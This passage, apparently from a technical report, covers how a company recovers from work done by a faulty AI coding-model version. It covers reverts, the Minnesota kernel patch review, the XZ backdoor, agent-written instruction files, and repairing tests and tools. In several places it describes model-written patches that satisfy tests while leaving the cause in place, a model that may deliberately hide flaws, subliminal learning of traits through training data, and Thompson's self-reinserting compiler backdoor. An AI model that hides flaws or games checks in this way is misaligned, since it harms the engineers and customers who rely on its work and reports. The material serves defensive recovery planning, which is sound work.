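Conflicts become more likely the more people edit the affected files. Somewhat encouragingly, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days, found less later rework per changed line after Claude Code's pull requests than after those of any other group, including humans. But *AgenticFlict* (2026), a data set of merge conflicts in agents' pull requests, shows that larger pull requests conflict more often. It covers merges, not reverts, but Git combines versions in much the same way for both, so large agent commits are probably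 harder to revert too. If several commits changed the same file, reverting the newest first helps because each revert clears the way for the next.

A team can also undo a whole pull request by reverting the merge that brought it in. *How to revert a faulty merge* (Torvalds and Hamano, 2008) describes a problem with merging the same branch again later. A merge copies a branch's changes into the main line and records that the main line now contains the branch. Reverting the merge undoes the changes but leaves the record. If someone then corrects the branch and merges it again, Git adds only the correction, because the history shows the original changes as already merged, and the main line is left with a correction to code that isn't there. To avoid this, the team has to revert the revert before merging again. If someone has rebuilt the branch from scratch, the team should merge it without reverting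 the revert, which would bring back the old changes and cause conflicts.

Torvalds also warns that reverting a large merge makes later bugs harder to trace. Engineers often use bisection to find the commit that caused a bug. They test a version halfway through the history, then repeat the process on the half that must contain the cause until one commit is left. If that commit is a revert that undid fifty others, they still don't know which of the fifty matters. Torvalds therefore advises teams to find the individual commit at fault whenever they can, and to fix or revert only that one.

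Reverts are rare, so few teams have much practice reverting code on a large scale. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that teams reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for the other three agents. These rates only include problems that someone noticed, so they are weak evidence about flaws that pass review, but they don't justify discarding all code written by agents.

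### The review of 435 commits from Minnesota

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used two invented identities to send the Linux kernel's maintainers a few patches meant to contain bugs, to see whether reviewers would catch them. According to LWN's account, quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, three of the patches contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of those. Another patch turned out to be valid because the researchers made a mistake with the bug they meant to include.

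The clean-up began the following April, when another developer at the university sent a buggy patch from an experimental static analysis tool. Kernel developers suspected that the experiment was still running. On April 21, in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, Kroah-Hartman (2021) posted 190 reverts of commits from the university's email addresses. To be safe, he wanted to remove the commits before reviewing them. Another 68 needed manual work, some because other developers had already reverted or corrected them. Kroah-Hartman took this as proof that the university's submissions were "almost universally wrong".

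Objections arrived within a day. Mukherjee (2021, *revert series of umn.edu commits for v5.11.y*) prepared the same reverts for seven older kernel versions that still received fixes. He found that 24 of the 190 already had a reply asking Kroah-Hartman not to revert. Levin, who also worked on those versions, suggested waiting until the main line had settled, and Kroah-Hartman agreed. The older versions therefore kept the suspect code for several more weeks.

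Other reverts got approval too easily. Daniel Vetter, a graphics developer, approved a batch of reverts after a quick look and wrote that he hadn't reviewed them carefully. Six days later, Kroah-Hartman was rechecking the whole batch and found that some of the original commits looked correct. Reverts evidently need as close a review as any other change.

Machek (2021), in *Second set of revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, questioned the point of reverting the university's commits. The three known-bad patches had never entered the kernel's repository and hadn't come from university addresses. In Machek's view, the university's other work had a normal error rate. Commenters on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued about the same question. One wanted projects to revert everything suspicious immediately and keep it out until somebody cleared it. Another replied that nobody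 could blindly revert 400 patches.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which includes several leading kernel developers, published the results on May 5. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* lists them:

| Result of the review | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 | 9.0% |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 | 5.7% |
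| No longer relevant | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |

Reverting all 435 would have removed about nine correct commits for every one that still needed fixing. It would also have reopened many old bugs, because almost all the patches addressed a real problem, though often an obscure one. Machek was roughly right about the error rate, and the first impression from the 68 difficult commits was badly wrong. An immediate revert would have made more sense if someone had been hiding backdoors in the kernel, and on April 21 the maintainers couldn't rule that out.

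Theodore Ts'o explained in the LWN comments that the developers dropped a revert if the original commit proved valid. Otherwise, they kept the revert and added a correct fix where the code needed one. *"Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review* (Kroah-Hartman, 2021), the final series, was posted on May 3 and contained seven plain reverts and 31 pairs of a revert and a fix. Each revert had an explanation. For example, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the crash one sound-card driver patch was supposed to prevent could never happen.

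He merged the series on May 13, without a few patches that people had asked him to drop. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, gives the final number of reverted patches as 37. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'char-misc-5.13-rc3'* includes thanks to more than 80 developers for reviews and fixes, and a commenter on LWN counted 85 reviewers in the board's report.

### The XZ maintainer's review

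XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In early 2024 a trusted contributor known as Jia Tan added a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) to releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had already packaged the bad release for its development branch. Its security team went back to version 5.4.5 on March 28, according to a changelog in Debian's *xz backdoor* (2024). The team named the package "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1" so that users' computers would treat the older program as an update and install it.

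Debian distributes XZ but doesn't develop it, so reverting to version 5.4.5 lost only a few months of other people's improvements. But Jia Tan had also created and signed that release. It turned out to be clean, but the maintainer didn't publish a check of it until after Debian had reverted. A company that goes back to a date shortly before the known fault takes the same risk of restoring bad code from the same source.

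The maintainer, known online as Larhzu, had a harder job because Jia Tan had contributed to much of the recent code. Larhzu (2024) published the first review notes on April 15, and the finished version and clean releases on May 29. The review took about two months.

The notes on the Tukaani project's website cover the commits from December 2022 to March 2024 month by month. Most entries just read "OK". Others describe ordinary mistakes, such as a copying error that somebody soon fixed, or a "less than" that should have been "less than or equal to" but made no practical difference. The review also led Larhzu to rework some clumsy code in May 2024. Several commits no longer mattered because the project had since removed the optional feature they belonged to.

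The malicious changes were few and some were tiny. One was a full stop in a build file, which prevented the build from detecting Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. Jia Tan had hidden the backdoor's code in what looked like test files. The trigger that activated it was only in the release packages, so even a perfect review of the Git commits would have missed the trigger.

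Larhzu therefore compared Jia Tan's other release packages with the repository. Apart from generated files, the contents matched, and rebuilding the translation files gave identical results. The shop would have to compare the programs on its servers with the reviewed code, or rebuild them from it.

The project also considered rewriting the Git history to remove the malicious files, which would have meant dropping eight commits. The main benefit would have been to stop antivirus programs from flagging the files, which are harmless without the trigger. The project decided to keep the history. A company in a recall has another reason to keep its history, because rewriting it would break any provenance record that refers to commit hashes.

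### What each group knew about authorship

Both reviews started from an author's name or address, as a recall starts from a model version, but neither label was as reliable as it looked.

| | Minnesota, 2021 | XZ, 2024 | A company with a faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | University email addresses | One contributor in one project | Provenance records, or the fault window and a detector |
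| Known gaps | The deliberate bugs came from other accounts | Two people sometimes committed work under each other's names | Missing trailers, aliases, rerouted requests |
| Who could fill the gaps | The researchers | The maintainer, from memory | Nobody, unless the company kept session logs |
| What reviewers looked for | Any mistake | A backdoor, and any mistake | Often one kind of fault |
| Size | 435 commits | About 16 months of one person's work | Possibly thousands of commits in many repositories |

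Counts of the University of Minnesota commits varied. Kroah-Hartman's first pass had 258, the board reviewed 435, and Sharma mentions more than 150. After the board's report, the university pointed out that the list omitted a Gmail account used by a visiting student, as Cook (2021) acknowledges in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. Maintainers had accepted none of that student's four patches, so the omission did no harm.

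The author names on the XZ commits were wrong in a different way. Some commits carried Jia Tan's name although Larhzu had written most of the code, and at least one carried Larhzu's name because both had agreed on it. Larhzu remembered mundane reasons for the odd time zones on such commits, which people had cited as signs of foul play.

A company can't count on either kind of help. An agent can't fill such gaps from memory, and the engineers who supervised it often can't either. But the company may know which mistake it is looking for. The kernel developers had to check each patch for every possible mistake, while the shop can look for commits that resend a request without checking the first one.

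### The cost of reviewing 12,000 commits

Suppose a large company finds that a faulty model version wrote 12,000 commits. The kernel developers had 85 reviewers for 435 commits, or about five commits each. At that pace, the company would need

12,000 × 85 / 435 ≈ 2,300 reviewers.

The kernel reviewers did this alongside their normal work, most of it in two weeks, and some of them surely reviewed far more than five commits. So the company could use fewer people if it had more time. If a review takes half an hour, the 12,000 commits would take 6,000 hours, which is 60 working days, or about three months, for fifty engineers reviewing two hours a day. If the results matched those for Minnesota, they would find about 1,100 commits to fix and spend most of their time on about 9,600 correct ones.

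Reverting everything without review might seem cheaper, but someone then has to redo the sound work. Let p be the share of faulty commits, r the time to review a commit, and w the time to redo a sound one. Leaving aside the repair of the faulty commits, which both methods require, reverting everything saves time only if

(1 − p) × w < r.

With Minnesota's 9% and half an hour per review, w would have to be less than 33 minutes. An agent can rewrite many commits faster than that. But someone has to review the new version too, which may well take as long as reviewing the old one, so the company saves time only if the new code is easier to check. The formula also leaves out the harm that faulty code does before it is reviewed. If the faulty code costs customers money every day, it can make sense to revert first and restore the sound commits later, as Kroah-Hartman originally planned.

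Narrowing the search saves the most time. If the company knows the flaw and a search for it leaves 1,500 of the 12,000 commits to review, the same fifty engineers can finish in about eight working days. They would miss any faulty commit that doesn't match the search.

### Rewriting and reviewing with AI

Rewriting a large program used to be too slow to consider in an emergency, but agents have changed this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervised Claude during the port. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support,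 put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

That comes to about 15 cents a line. If each of the 12,000 commits had added 100 lines, rewriting all of those lines at the same price would cost about $180,000. The 6,000 hours of human review would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour, so the company could probably afford the new code more easily than the review.

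The comparison somewhat favors rewriting, because engineers porting a program can usually check the new version against a working original by giving both the same inputs and comparing the results. In a recall, the original program is suspect. A faithful port of the shop's payment code would also charge customers twice, and it would pass the faulty version's test. The shop would have to give the agent a new description of what the code should do, for instance that a customer pays at most once per order. It would also have to keep the old code and its tests out of the agent's context, or at least tell the agent not to treat them as correct.

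Agents can also write the reverts. *Skill Issue* (2026) describes a project that had a language model undo old pull requests in current code to create practice tasks for coding agents. A later check rejected 56 of 280 results. In 36 of them, the model had removed an import (a line that makes code from another file available) that the remaining code needed, so the program no longer compiled. In 26, it had removed the only call to a function but left the function in place. Six had both defects.

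Of the 56 rejected results, 36 had already passed an automatic check. A revert passed the check if it made a particular test fail, so a revert that stopped the program from compiling could pass too, because a program that doesn't compile fails every test. A company that wants its tests to pass would notice such a failure immediately. The leftover functions are harder to notice because unused code breaks nothing, but another agent may later find one and start using it again.

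Fixing the faulty code directly is harder for models, at least when the fault affects several parts of a program. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this at the security company 1Password in 2026 for their paper *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities in well-known software, including Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. Developers had disclosed all six between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the official fixes in training. The researchers varied how much the models could test their own work and how complete and correct the instructions were.

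A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change anything else. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Some patches subtly changed how the program behaved. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to alter a program's behavior, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix the known ones.

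The test was hard because the researchers deliberately chose flaws whose official fixes affected several files, functions or code paths, and they gave the models wrong information in some runs. Many repairs in a recall would be simpler, more like the hundreds of similar fixes that Claude shipped at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the study, which may do considerably better, just as Opus 4.7 found the caching bug that Opus 4.6 had missed. A company should therefore measure how well its current model repairs the fault on a few dozen commits that people have already checked before using it on thousands.

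AI reviewers can reduce the work for people, but they may make the same mistakes. Suppose two models review the 1,100 faulty commits and each misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 4% of the commits, or 44, get past both. If they miss the same commits, 220 get through, as many as with one reviewer. Two versions of the same model share much of their training, so their misses are probably closer to the second case, and the faulty version itself is the most obvious reviewer to avoid.

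Mierczuk and colleagues had each patch graded by the model that wrote it and by the other company's model. The two models differed systematically in how they judged their own work, so the researchers averaged the grades and passed disagreements to people. A recall could use the same arrangement. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because Kordonsky and colleagues found that models from different companies make many of the same security mistakes. A person should still check a sample of the commits that both models approve.

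Faster review also makes repairs the bottleneck. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that after Microsoft got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, in April 2026 alone. Engineers couldn't patch bugs as fast as the model found them, and a manager described "a mad dash" to catch up.

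Microsoft fixed the critical and important bugs first and planned to deal with the moderate ones later. The internal documents didn't mention low-severity bugs. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic, told ProPublica that this approach may underestimate the risk, because an attacker can combine four minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft replied that it has long taken such combinations into account. Nguyen's concern is quite relevant to a recall, because a faulty version may have left the same small flaw in many connected programs, and reviewers who rate each commit separately could call every instance minor.

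### Which option suits which fault

For a general loss of quality, the company should leave most of the code in place. If failures rise from 10% to 13% of commits, the 12,000 commits include about 1,560 bad ones, of which about 1,200 would have been bad anyway. Reverting everything would remove 10,440 sound commits to eliminate 360 extra failures. It makes more sense to review the code where mistakes do the most harm, such as payments and logins, and fix the rest during normal maintenance.

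When a recognizable flaw recurs, engineers can search for it and apply a standard repair. One engineer writes the correct pattern, such as a check for an earlier charge before each payment retry, and colleagues review it thoroughly. Agents can then apply it wherever the search finds the flaw, while people check the difficult cases and a sample of the others. This is usually better than reverting because it keeps the useful part of each change and the later code that depends on it. Reverting is better for a recent commit that nobody has built on, as long as the old behavior is acceptable.

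If the faulty version wrote both the code and its tests, a review can't rely on those tests. For small but important code such as the payment function, rewriting it from a new specification may be quicker than working out which parts to trust. For a large program, the company would probably do better to write new checks first and use them to decide which parts to replace.

If the model may have deliberately hidden flaws in the code, the company has to assume that ordinary review will miss some of them. For its most sensitive systems, it should do what Debian did and immediately restore a version from before the agent had access, even if that discards good work. It can then review the discarded commits one by one, as Larhzu did, and restore only those that someone has confirmed are safe. The reviewers should include people and a model from a different developer, and they also need to compare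 the running programs with the code. If a system is too large to review this way, rewriting it from the last trusted version may be the only practical option, even though checking the new code also takes effort.

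## Correcting documents, prompts, tests and tools

Repaired code can become faulty again if people and agents keep using the documents, instructions, tests and tools that the faulty model produced. A developer at the shop could remove the blind retries from the payment code, and an agent could later put them back because the instruction file still requires them. Each type of artifact passes on faults differently and needs a different kind of correction.

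### Documents

According to the shop's manual page, customers should wait because the system will retry automatically. Support staff paste that advice into emails, a trainer puts it on a slide, and an agent summarizes the page for the help desk's chatbot. Correcting the page does not correct these copies. People who have already read the page have little reason to return to it, so most will never see the correction.

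People usually discover a mistake in a document when someone acts on it or when two pages contradict each other, because the mistake doesn't stop a program from building or make a test fail. At the shop, the first sign might be a customer who waited as advised and then paid twice.

The shop should keep the page at the same address, correct it, and add a dated note explaining what was wrong and what readers should do now. If it deleted the page, someone with an old copy would have nowhere to look for the correction. Email records can identify people who received the old advice, and a search for distinctive sentences will find pasted copies. The shop needs its session logs to find summaries, because they rarely repeat the original wording. It's safer to write a new summary from the corrected page than to patch the old one. If the chatbot searches an index of documents, the shop also has to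 rebuild that index.

### What Wikipedia could do with labeled pages

Wikipedia's volunteers have cleaned up documents on a large scale, with good records of who or what produced them. In one case, according to Wikipedia's content translation tool page, a configuration error let the tool supply editors with machine translations into English from at least December 11, 2015 to July 26, 2016. Editors were supposed to correct each translation before publishing it. By one estimate, 95% of the articles made with the tool in that period were unacceptable without significant work. Some mistakes were easy to overlook, since a translation that drops a "not" can read well and mean the opposite of the original.

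The volunteers had a fault window of about seven and a half months and a list of the affected pages. They adopted a temporary rule that let administrators delete these pages without the usual discussion. This was easy to justify because 95% of the pages were bad. By the comparison used for the 12,000 commits, deleting everything saves time if redoing a sound page takes less than 20 times as long as reviewing a page (1 / 0.05 = 20). The original articles also still existed in other languages, so someone could translate them again.

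Wikipedia has since dropped the rule. Editors may now move the remaining pages to draft space, an area outside the published encyclopedia, because most of them needed review rather than quick deletion. Editors had presumably deleted the worst pages first, so those that remained were better on average. A company could plan for the same shift by setting in advance the failure rate below which it will stop removing documents in bulk and start reviewing them.

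Labels on translated articles are also useful in normal times. *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles*, an analysis of the same tool, finds that editors delete about 3% of the articles people create with it and about 12% of other new articles. Every quarter, the team behind the tool uses such figures to adjust how much of a machine translation people must revise before they can publish it. The 3% is a deletion rate and the 95% was an estimate of quality on one Wikipedia, so they aren't directly comparable. But deleting everything with the tool's label, whatever its date, would probably destroy a lot of good articles. The label needs a date and a setting, as the label "Opus 4.6" did in spring 2026.

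Wikipedia has a similar procedure for editors who repeatedly copy copyrighted text. Volunteers open an investigation and review the editor's past contributions. The instructions in Wikipedia's *Contributor copyright investigations/Subpage* let them assume, without further evidence, that all of the editor's major contributions break the rules, and remove them. The editor may help rewrite the text but may not judge whether any contribution is a violation. A company could likewise presume that important documents written by a faulty model version are wrong until someone confirms them.

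Even with that shortcut, more than 100,000 edits were awaiting review in these investigations in August 2023, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject Copyright Cleanup/2023 backlog drive*. At five minutes each, they would take one person more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A separate queue, CopyPatrol, which flags possible copying in recent edits, had only about 70 open reports at a time. Other Wikipedia projects had reduced their backlogs by awarding points for reviews, but the drive's organizers doubted that this would work for copyright.

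People may disagree about what to do with a set of pages even when they know who wrote them. In July 2023, a Wikipedia editor proposed moving 1,182 very short biographies of cricketers out of the encyclopedia. A single contributor had mass-created all of them, and the proposal listed every one. The discussion on *Village pump (proposals)* ended about six weeks later without a consensus for this or any other solution, although participants agreed that "something" should be done. A company's managers can simply decide, but it would still help to agree on a rule before anyone starts defending particular pages.

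### Instruction files and skills

Every agent that later works in a repository reads its instruction file, so a sound model can keep applying rules that a faulty model wrote. Skills have a similar effect. They are saved procedures, often with scripts, that the harness loads when a task seems to need them. Both can spread quickly. Harnesses include a command that has the agent write the instruction file, so a faulty version could have written these files for hundreds of repositories.

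In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested how instruction files, which are often named AGENTS.md, affect agents' work. They gave four combinations of agent and model 300 tasks from popular projects that had no instruction files and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that did. Each agent attempted the tasks without a file and with one it had written using the command recommended for that agent. In the lesser-known projects, it also attempted them with the project developers' file.

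| Instruction file | Projects | Change in share of tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | Popular | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Written by the agent | Lesser-known | −2 points | +23% |
| From the developers | Lesser-known | +2.4 points | Higher |

None of the three changes in the share of tasks solved was statistically significant, but developer-written files did significantly better than agent-written ones. The agents followed the instructions well, so they explored and tested more, which raised the cost. The researchers recommend leaving out agent-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere in the project.

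Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex. Over 288 runs on 17 tasks, instruction files made no measurable difference to whether the agents succeeded, though the experiment could not rule out effects smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. Agents failed mostly because they designed a feature badly or connected its parts wrongly, and a file about the repository couldn't help with that.

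These findings make the repair fairly easy. Agents follow the files, so a faulty rule probably has an effect. But deleting a machine-written file is unlikely to make agents less successful and should make them cheaper to run. If the shop can't tell which lines are sound, it can delete the whole file. Someone should read the file first, though, because it may contain rules that no test checks, such as a ban on copying customer data. Neither study examined files with harmful rules, and Gloaguen and colleagues used models that are now old.

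The developers' files in the 138 tasks averaged 641 words, so they don't take long to read. At five minutes each, 2,000 files of that length would take about 170 hours, compared with 6,000 hours for the 12,000 commits. The reader can ask whether anyone knows a reason for each line from the fault window, and delete the line if nobody does.

A faulty instruction typically leads different model versions to make the same odd choice. If the good version also adds three retries, engineers should look at what it read. After correcting the file, they need to find copies in templates for new projects, developers' personal settings and shared skill libraries. They also have to end running sessions, because those agents still have the old text in their context, and remove saved notes that could lead an agent to restore the deleted line. They can then run a few sample tasks with the old and new files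 to see whether the retries disappear.

### Agents copy flaws from nearby code

An agent can pick up a flaw from the code around its task even without a faulty instruction. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured this. In each, the researchers gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the existing code.

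In the first experiment, agents wrote the server side of a web application in a repository that already contained other, independent applications. The 96 tasks covered 24 kinds of application in each of four programming frameworks. The researchers tested each result for correct behavior and then attacked it, for example by trying to read files it should have protected. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of results that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than when the repository contained no other applications.

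The second experiment used five well-known projects in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let a program read or overwrite the wrong memory. The researchers removed the code at the site of a known flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the repository included the necessary check in one version and lacked it in the other. Across 20 such pairs, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure examples.

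The gap is larger in the second experiment partly because it compares insecure examples with secure ones, while the first compares insecure examples with no examples. The C and C++ examples also closely resembled the missing code, so the agents had more reason to imitate them. The shop's payment helper is more like the second case, since any agent writing a request to an outside company will probably look at how the existing code does it.

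All the models did worse with insecure examples, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers tested only on the C and C++ tasks. Instructions to follow the existing style made agents copy more flaws, while warnings about security or about the existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Agents wrote more secure code when the neighboring code was secure than when there was none. During a recall, the shop could suspend any general instruction to match existing code and point agents to one corrected example instead.

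When the researchers had agents review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written it that way, they attributed the choice in 76.5% of cases to similar code elsewhere. The shop could therefore require agents to review each new change in a separate step, which should catch many of the copies. It could also ask an agent which code it had followed. The answer may be wrong, but it gives an engineer a specific place to check.

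### Repairing the tests before the code

The agent's test at the shop fails if a developer removes the blind retry, and anyone who trusts the test will conclude that the developer broke something. An agent told to make all tests pass may put the retry back. The shop therefore has to correct the test before changing the payment code.

The new test, like the rewritten code, should start from a description of what the shop wants. Gloaguen and colleagues offer a useful model, since they had to write tests for their 138 tasks because many of the original pull requests had none. They had an agent write the tests from a description of the task and the original developers' solution. They confirmed that the tests failed before the solution was applied and passed afterwards. Finally, they read the tests and improved any that fitted the original solution so closely that they might have rejected other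 correct ones.

The shop's new test should check that a customer pays exactly once per order, even if the card processor responds late. The test has to fail on the agent's payment code, to show that it detects the fault, and pass on correct code, which may not exist yet. Until the code is repaired, a developer can mark the test as an expected failure so that it doesn't block everyone else's work, then remove the mark when the repair is ready.

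Code that passes its tests can still contain mistakes. On average, the tests for the 138 tasks ran 75% of the changed code, but for one task they ran only 2.5%. A test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs, and it may run a line without checking the result.

*PROBE* (2026) suggests that if the shop skipped this work and asked an agent to look for faults in the whole repository, the agent would miss most of them. The study compared the bugs that agents reported in snapshots of repositories with those that maintainers later fixed. Agents given a general request to audit the repository found less than 1% of the maintainers' bugs. With a harness built for the purpose, the best of ten models found 20.8%, and no more than 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. Most of the other reports described real bugs. An open-ended search would thus give the shop many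 new problems to consider without much assurance that the original one was fixed. A test for double charges is more useful here because it checks for that specific fault.

### Tools and the compiler that reinserted its own flaw

The agent also wrote a script that imitates a slow card processor. Suppose the script discards the first request, while the real processor completes it and answers late. With this script, the faulty code charges the customer only once, so even the new test would pass. The shop has to repair the script before it can rely on any test that uses it.

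Scripts that build programs or generate code can spread a fault even further. The usual signs are the same mistake in many files that nobody wrote by hand, or a corrected file that reverts after the next build. Engineers need to fix the tool rather than the individual files, then run it again on the original inputs and compare the new files with the old. Only files that differ, and whatever depended on them, need more attention.

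The hardest case is a tool that helps produce its own next version. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this case in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a form a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so developers use the current compiler to build the next one.

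Thompson's attack has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that it recognizes the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the result.
2. Change it again so that it also recognizes the compiler's own source code and adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. Build the compiler, then delete both changes from its source code.

The source code is now clean, so reviewing it will never reveal the attack. The compiler in use still contains both changes and puts them back into every new compiler it builds from that source.

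David A. Wheeler developed a check for this, called diverse double-compiling, and described it fully in a 2009 dissertation. The check needs the compiler's source code and a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the independent compiler. If A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles s, the check is:

```
X = the result of compiling s with T
Y = the result of compiling s with X
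Compare Y with A, byte by byte
```

X will usually differ from A because T translates in its own way. But X and A should behave identically, since both come from the same source code. They should therefore produce identical files when they compile s, and Y should match A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't contain the same attack, Y and A will differ.

T can be slow, old or even flawed, provided the flaws don't affect this compilation. The compilers have to produce the same output each time from the same input. A difference can come from an attack, but also from a date stored in the file. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, which may still contain mistakes.

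### How far the comparison with agents holds

An agent that maintains its own instruction file, skills and scripts resembles Thompson's compiler in that each version of these files influences the agent that writes the next one. If an engineer deletes the retry rule from the instruction file, the next agent could restore it, even with a faultless model, because a saved skill includes the step "make sure the project's retry rule is present".

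But such a fault is easier to find than Thompson's, because instructions, skills and scripts are text that an engineer can read. It also reproduces itself less reliably. Thompson's compiler reinserts its changes every time, whereas the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments copied flaws more often when they had bad examples, but not always. A company that keeps removing the faulty text has a reasonable chance of getting rid of it.

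Wheeler's exact comparison doesn't work on what agents write, because two agents with the same instructions will write different scripts, and one agent may write different scripts on two attempts. The shop can instead compare what the scripts do. It could have a different model write a code generator from the same description, without access to the old files. The shop could then run both generators on the same inputs. Any difference in the output needs an explanation. Matching outputs are weaker evidence than a match between compilers, since both generators may contain the same mistake.

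Some developers avoid depending on an unknown compiler by building their tools in stages, starting from a program small enough for people to check by hand. A company can rebuild an agent in a similar way, starting with a trusted model version, an empty memory, no saved skills and a short instruction file that a person wrote. It would then add back the old skills and scripts one at a time as people approve them.

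The comparison with Thompson's compiler is closest when the fault is in a model's weights, because nobody can read weights the way an engineer reads an instruction file, and a developer may train the next model on the faulty one's output.

### Faulty text as training data

If the shop trained its own model on September's commits, the model could learn to resend charges from code that does so. The same could happen to any developer that trains a model on public repositories containing the faulty version's code. Removing the examples that contain the flaw would normally prevent this, but one line of research suggests it might not always be enough.

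Cloud and colleagues (2025) called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a later paper on its cause, describes the basic experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes took on the trait. In the cat example, it gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" and named the cat as its favorite animal.

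Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Other researchers later found it in one of Google's small Gemma models. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so a company that trains an unrelated model on the faulty version's output should worry mainly about flaws in the examples themselves. A developer whose next model starts from the same base as the faulty one has more reason for caution.

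The 2026 paper narrows the risk further by attributing the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small number of new ones. The researchers worked with open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are harder to explain. If the researchers are right, the risk is greatest for companies that adapt an existing model this way, as a shop most likely would. These experiments tested traits such as a fondness for cats, and they don't show that a specific coding mistake, such as skipping a payment check, would spread through unrelated text.

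If a company has kept records of where its training data came from, it can easily leave out everything the faulty version wrote during the fault window, including examples that look fine. If it has already trained a model on that material, it should restore the weights saved before that training and retrain with clean data. Further training on corrected examples may hide the faulty behavior without removing it.

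### The order of repair

The shop should repair its tools first, then tests, instructions and code, and finally documents, so that each repair relies on things that are already sound.

| Order | Repair at the shop | Problem if the shop did it later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools | Make the imitation processor complete the first charge and answer late | The new test would pass on faulty code |
| 2. Tests | Require exactly one charge per order | Developers would mistake a correct repair for a new fault |
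| 3. Instructions | Delete the retry rule, along with matching skills and saved notes | Agents repairing the code would add more retries |
| 4. Code | Correct the payment function, then the code that copied it | The new manual would describe behavior that the program didn't have yet |
| 5. Documents | Rewrite the manual page to match the repaired program | |

Engineers should correct the tests before the instructions because they need the tests to see whether agents do better with the corrected instruction file. In the code, it makes sense to start with the functions that people and agents copy most, since new copies can appear every day. The shop should also wait until the code is repaired before training any model on its repository.

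Some measures are too urgent to take in sequence. The shop should stop the automatic retries on the first day, even if payments then fail more often, and put a warning on the manual page at the same time. It can rewrite the full page once the program's behavior is settled.

The order can also become circular, because engineers normally use tests to check a tool and tools to run the tests. Someone has to check one or the other against evidence that the faulty version didn't produce. For the imitation processor, a developer could take a few real cases of slow payments from the card company's records and work out by hand how many charges each should produce.

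## Undoing changes to configuration, infrastructure and the outside world

After the shop has repaired its files, its servers may still be running with three retries, and the customers who paid twice still don't have their money back. Git keeps the old versions of files, but it doesn't record what a server is doing now or what a bank has received. Engineers have to find out both before they change anything.

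### When the live setting differs from the file

Many companies describe their servers, networks and permissions in files, which a program applies to the live systems. During an outage, an engineer or an agent may change a server directly and never update the file. Reverting the file won't undo that change, because the file never contained it. Applying the file again can undo too much, because it also overwrites urgent fixes that people made by hand.

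Other people also keep changing the same settings, so restoring an old version can erase their changes too. Suppose that on September 4 an agent running the faulty version changed the shop's firewall, the filter that controls which computers may connect, to let in an outside accountant. Two weeks later, a colleague added a new warehouse to the same rule. If an engineer restores the rule as it was on September 3, both the accountant and the warehouse lose their connections.

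To avoid this, the engineer needs the value from before the agent's change, the value the agent wrote, and the live value. A Git revert compares versions of a file in much the same way.

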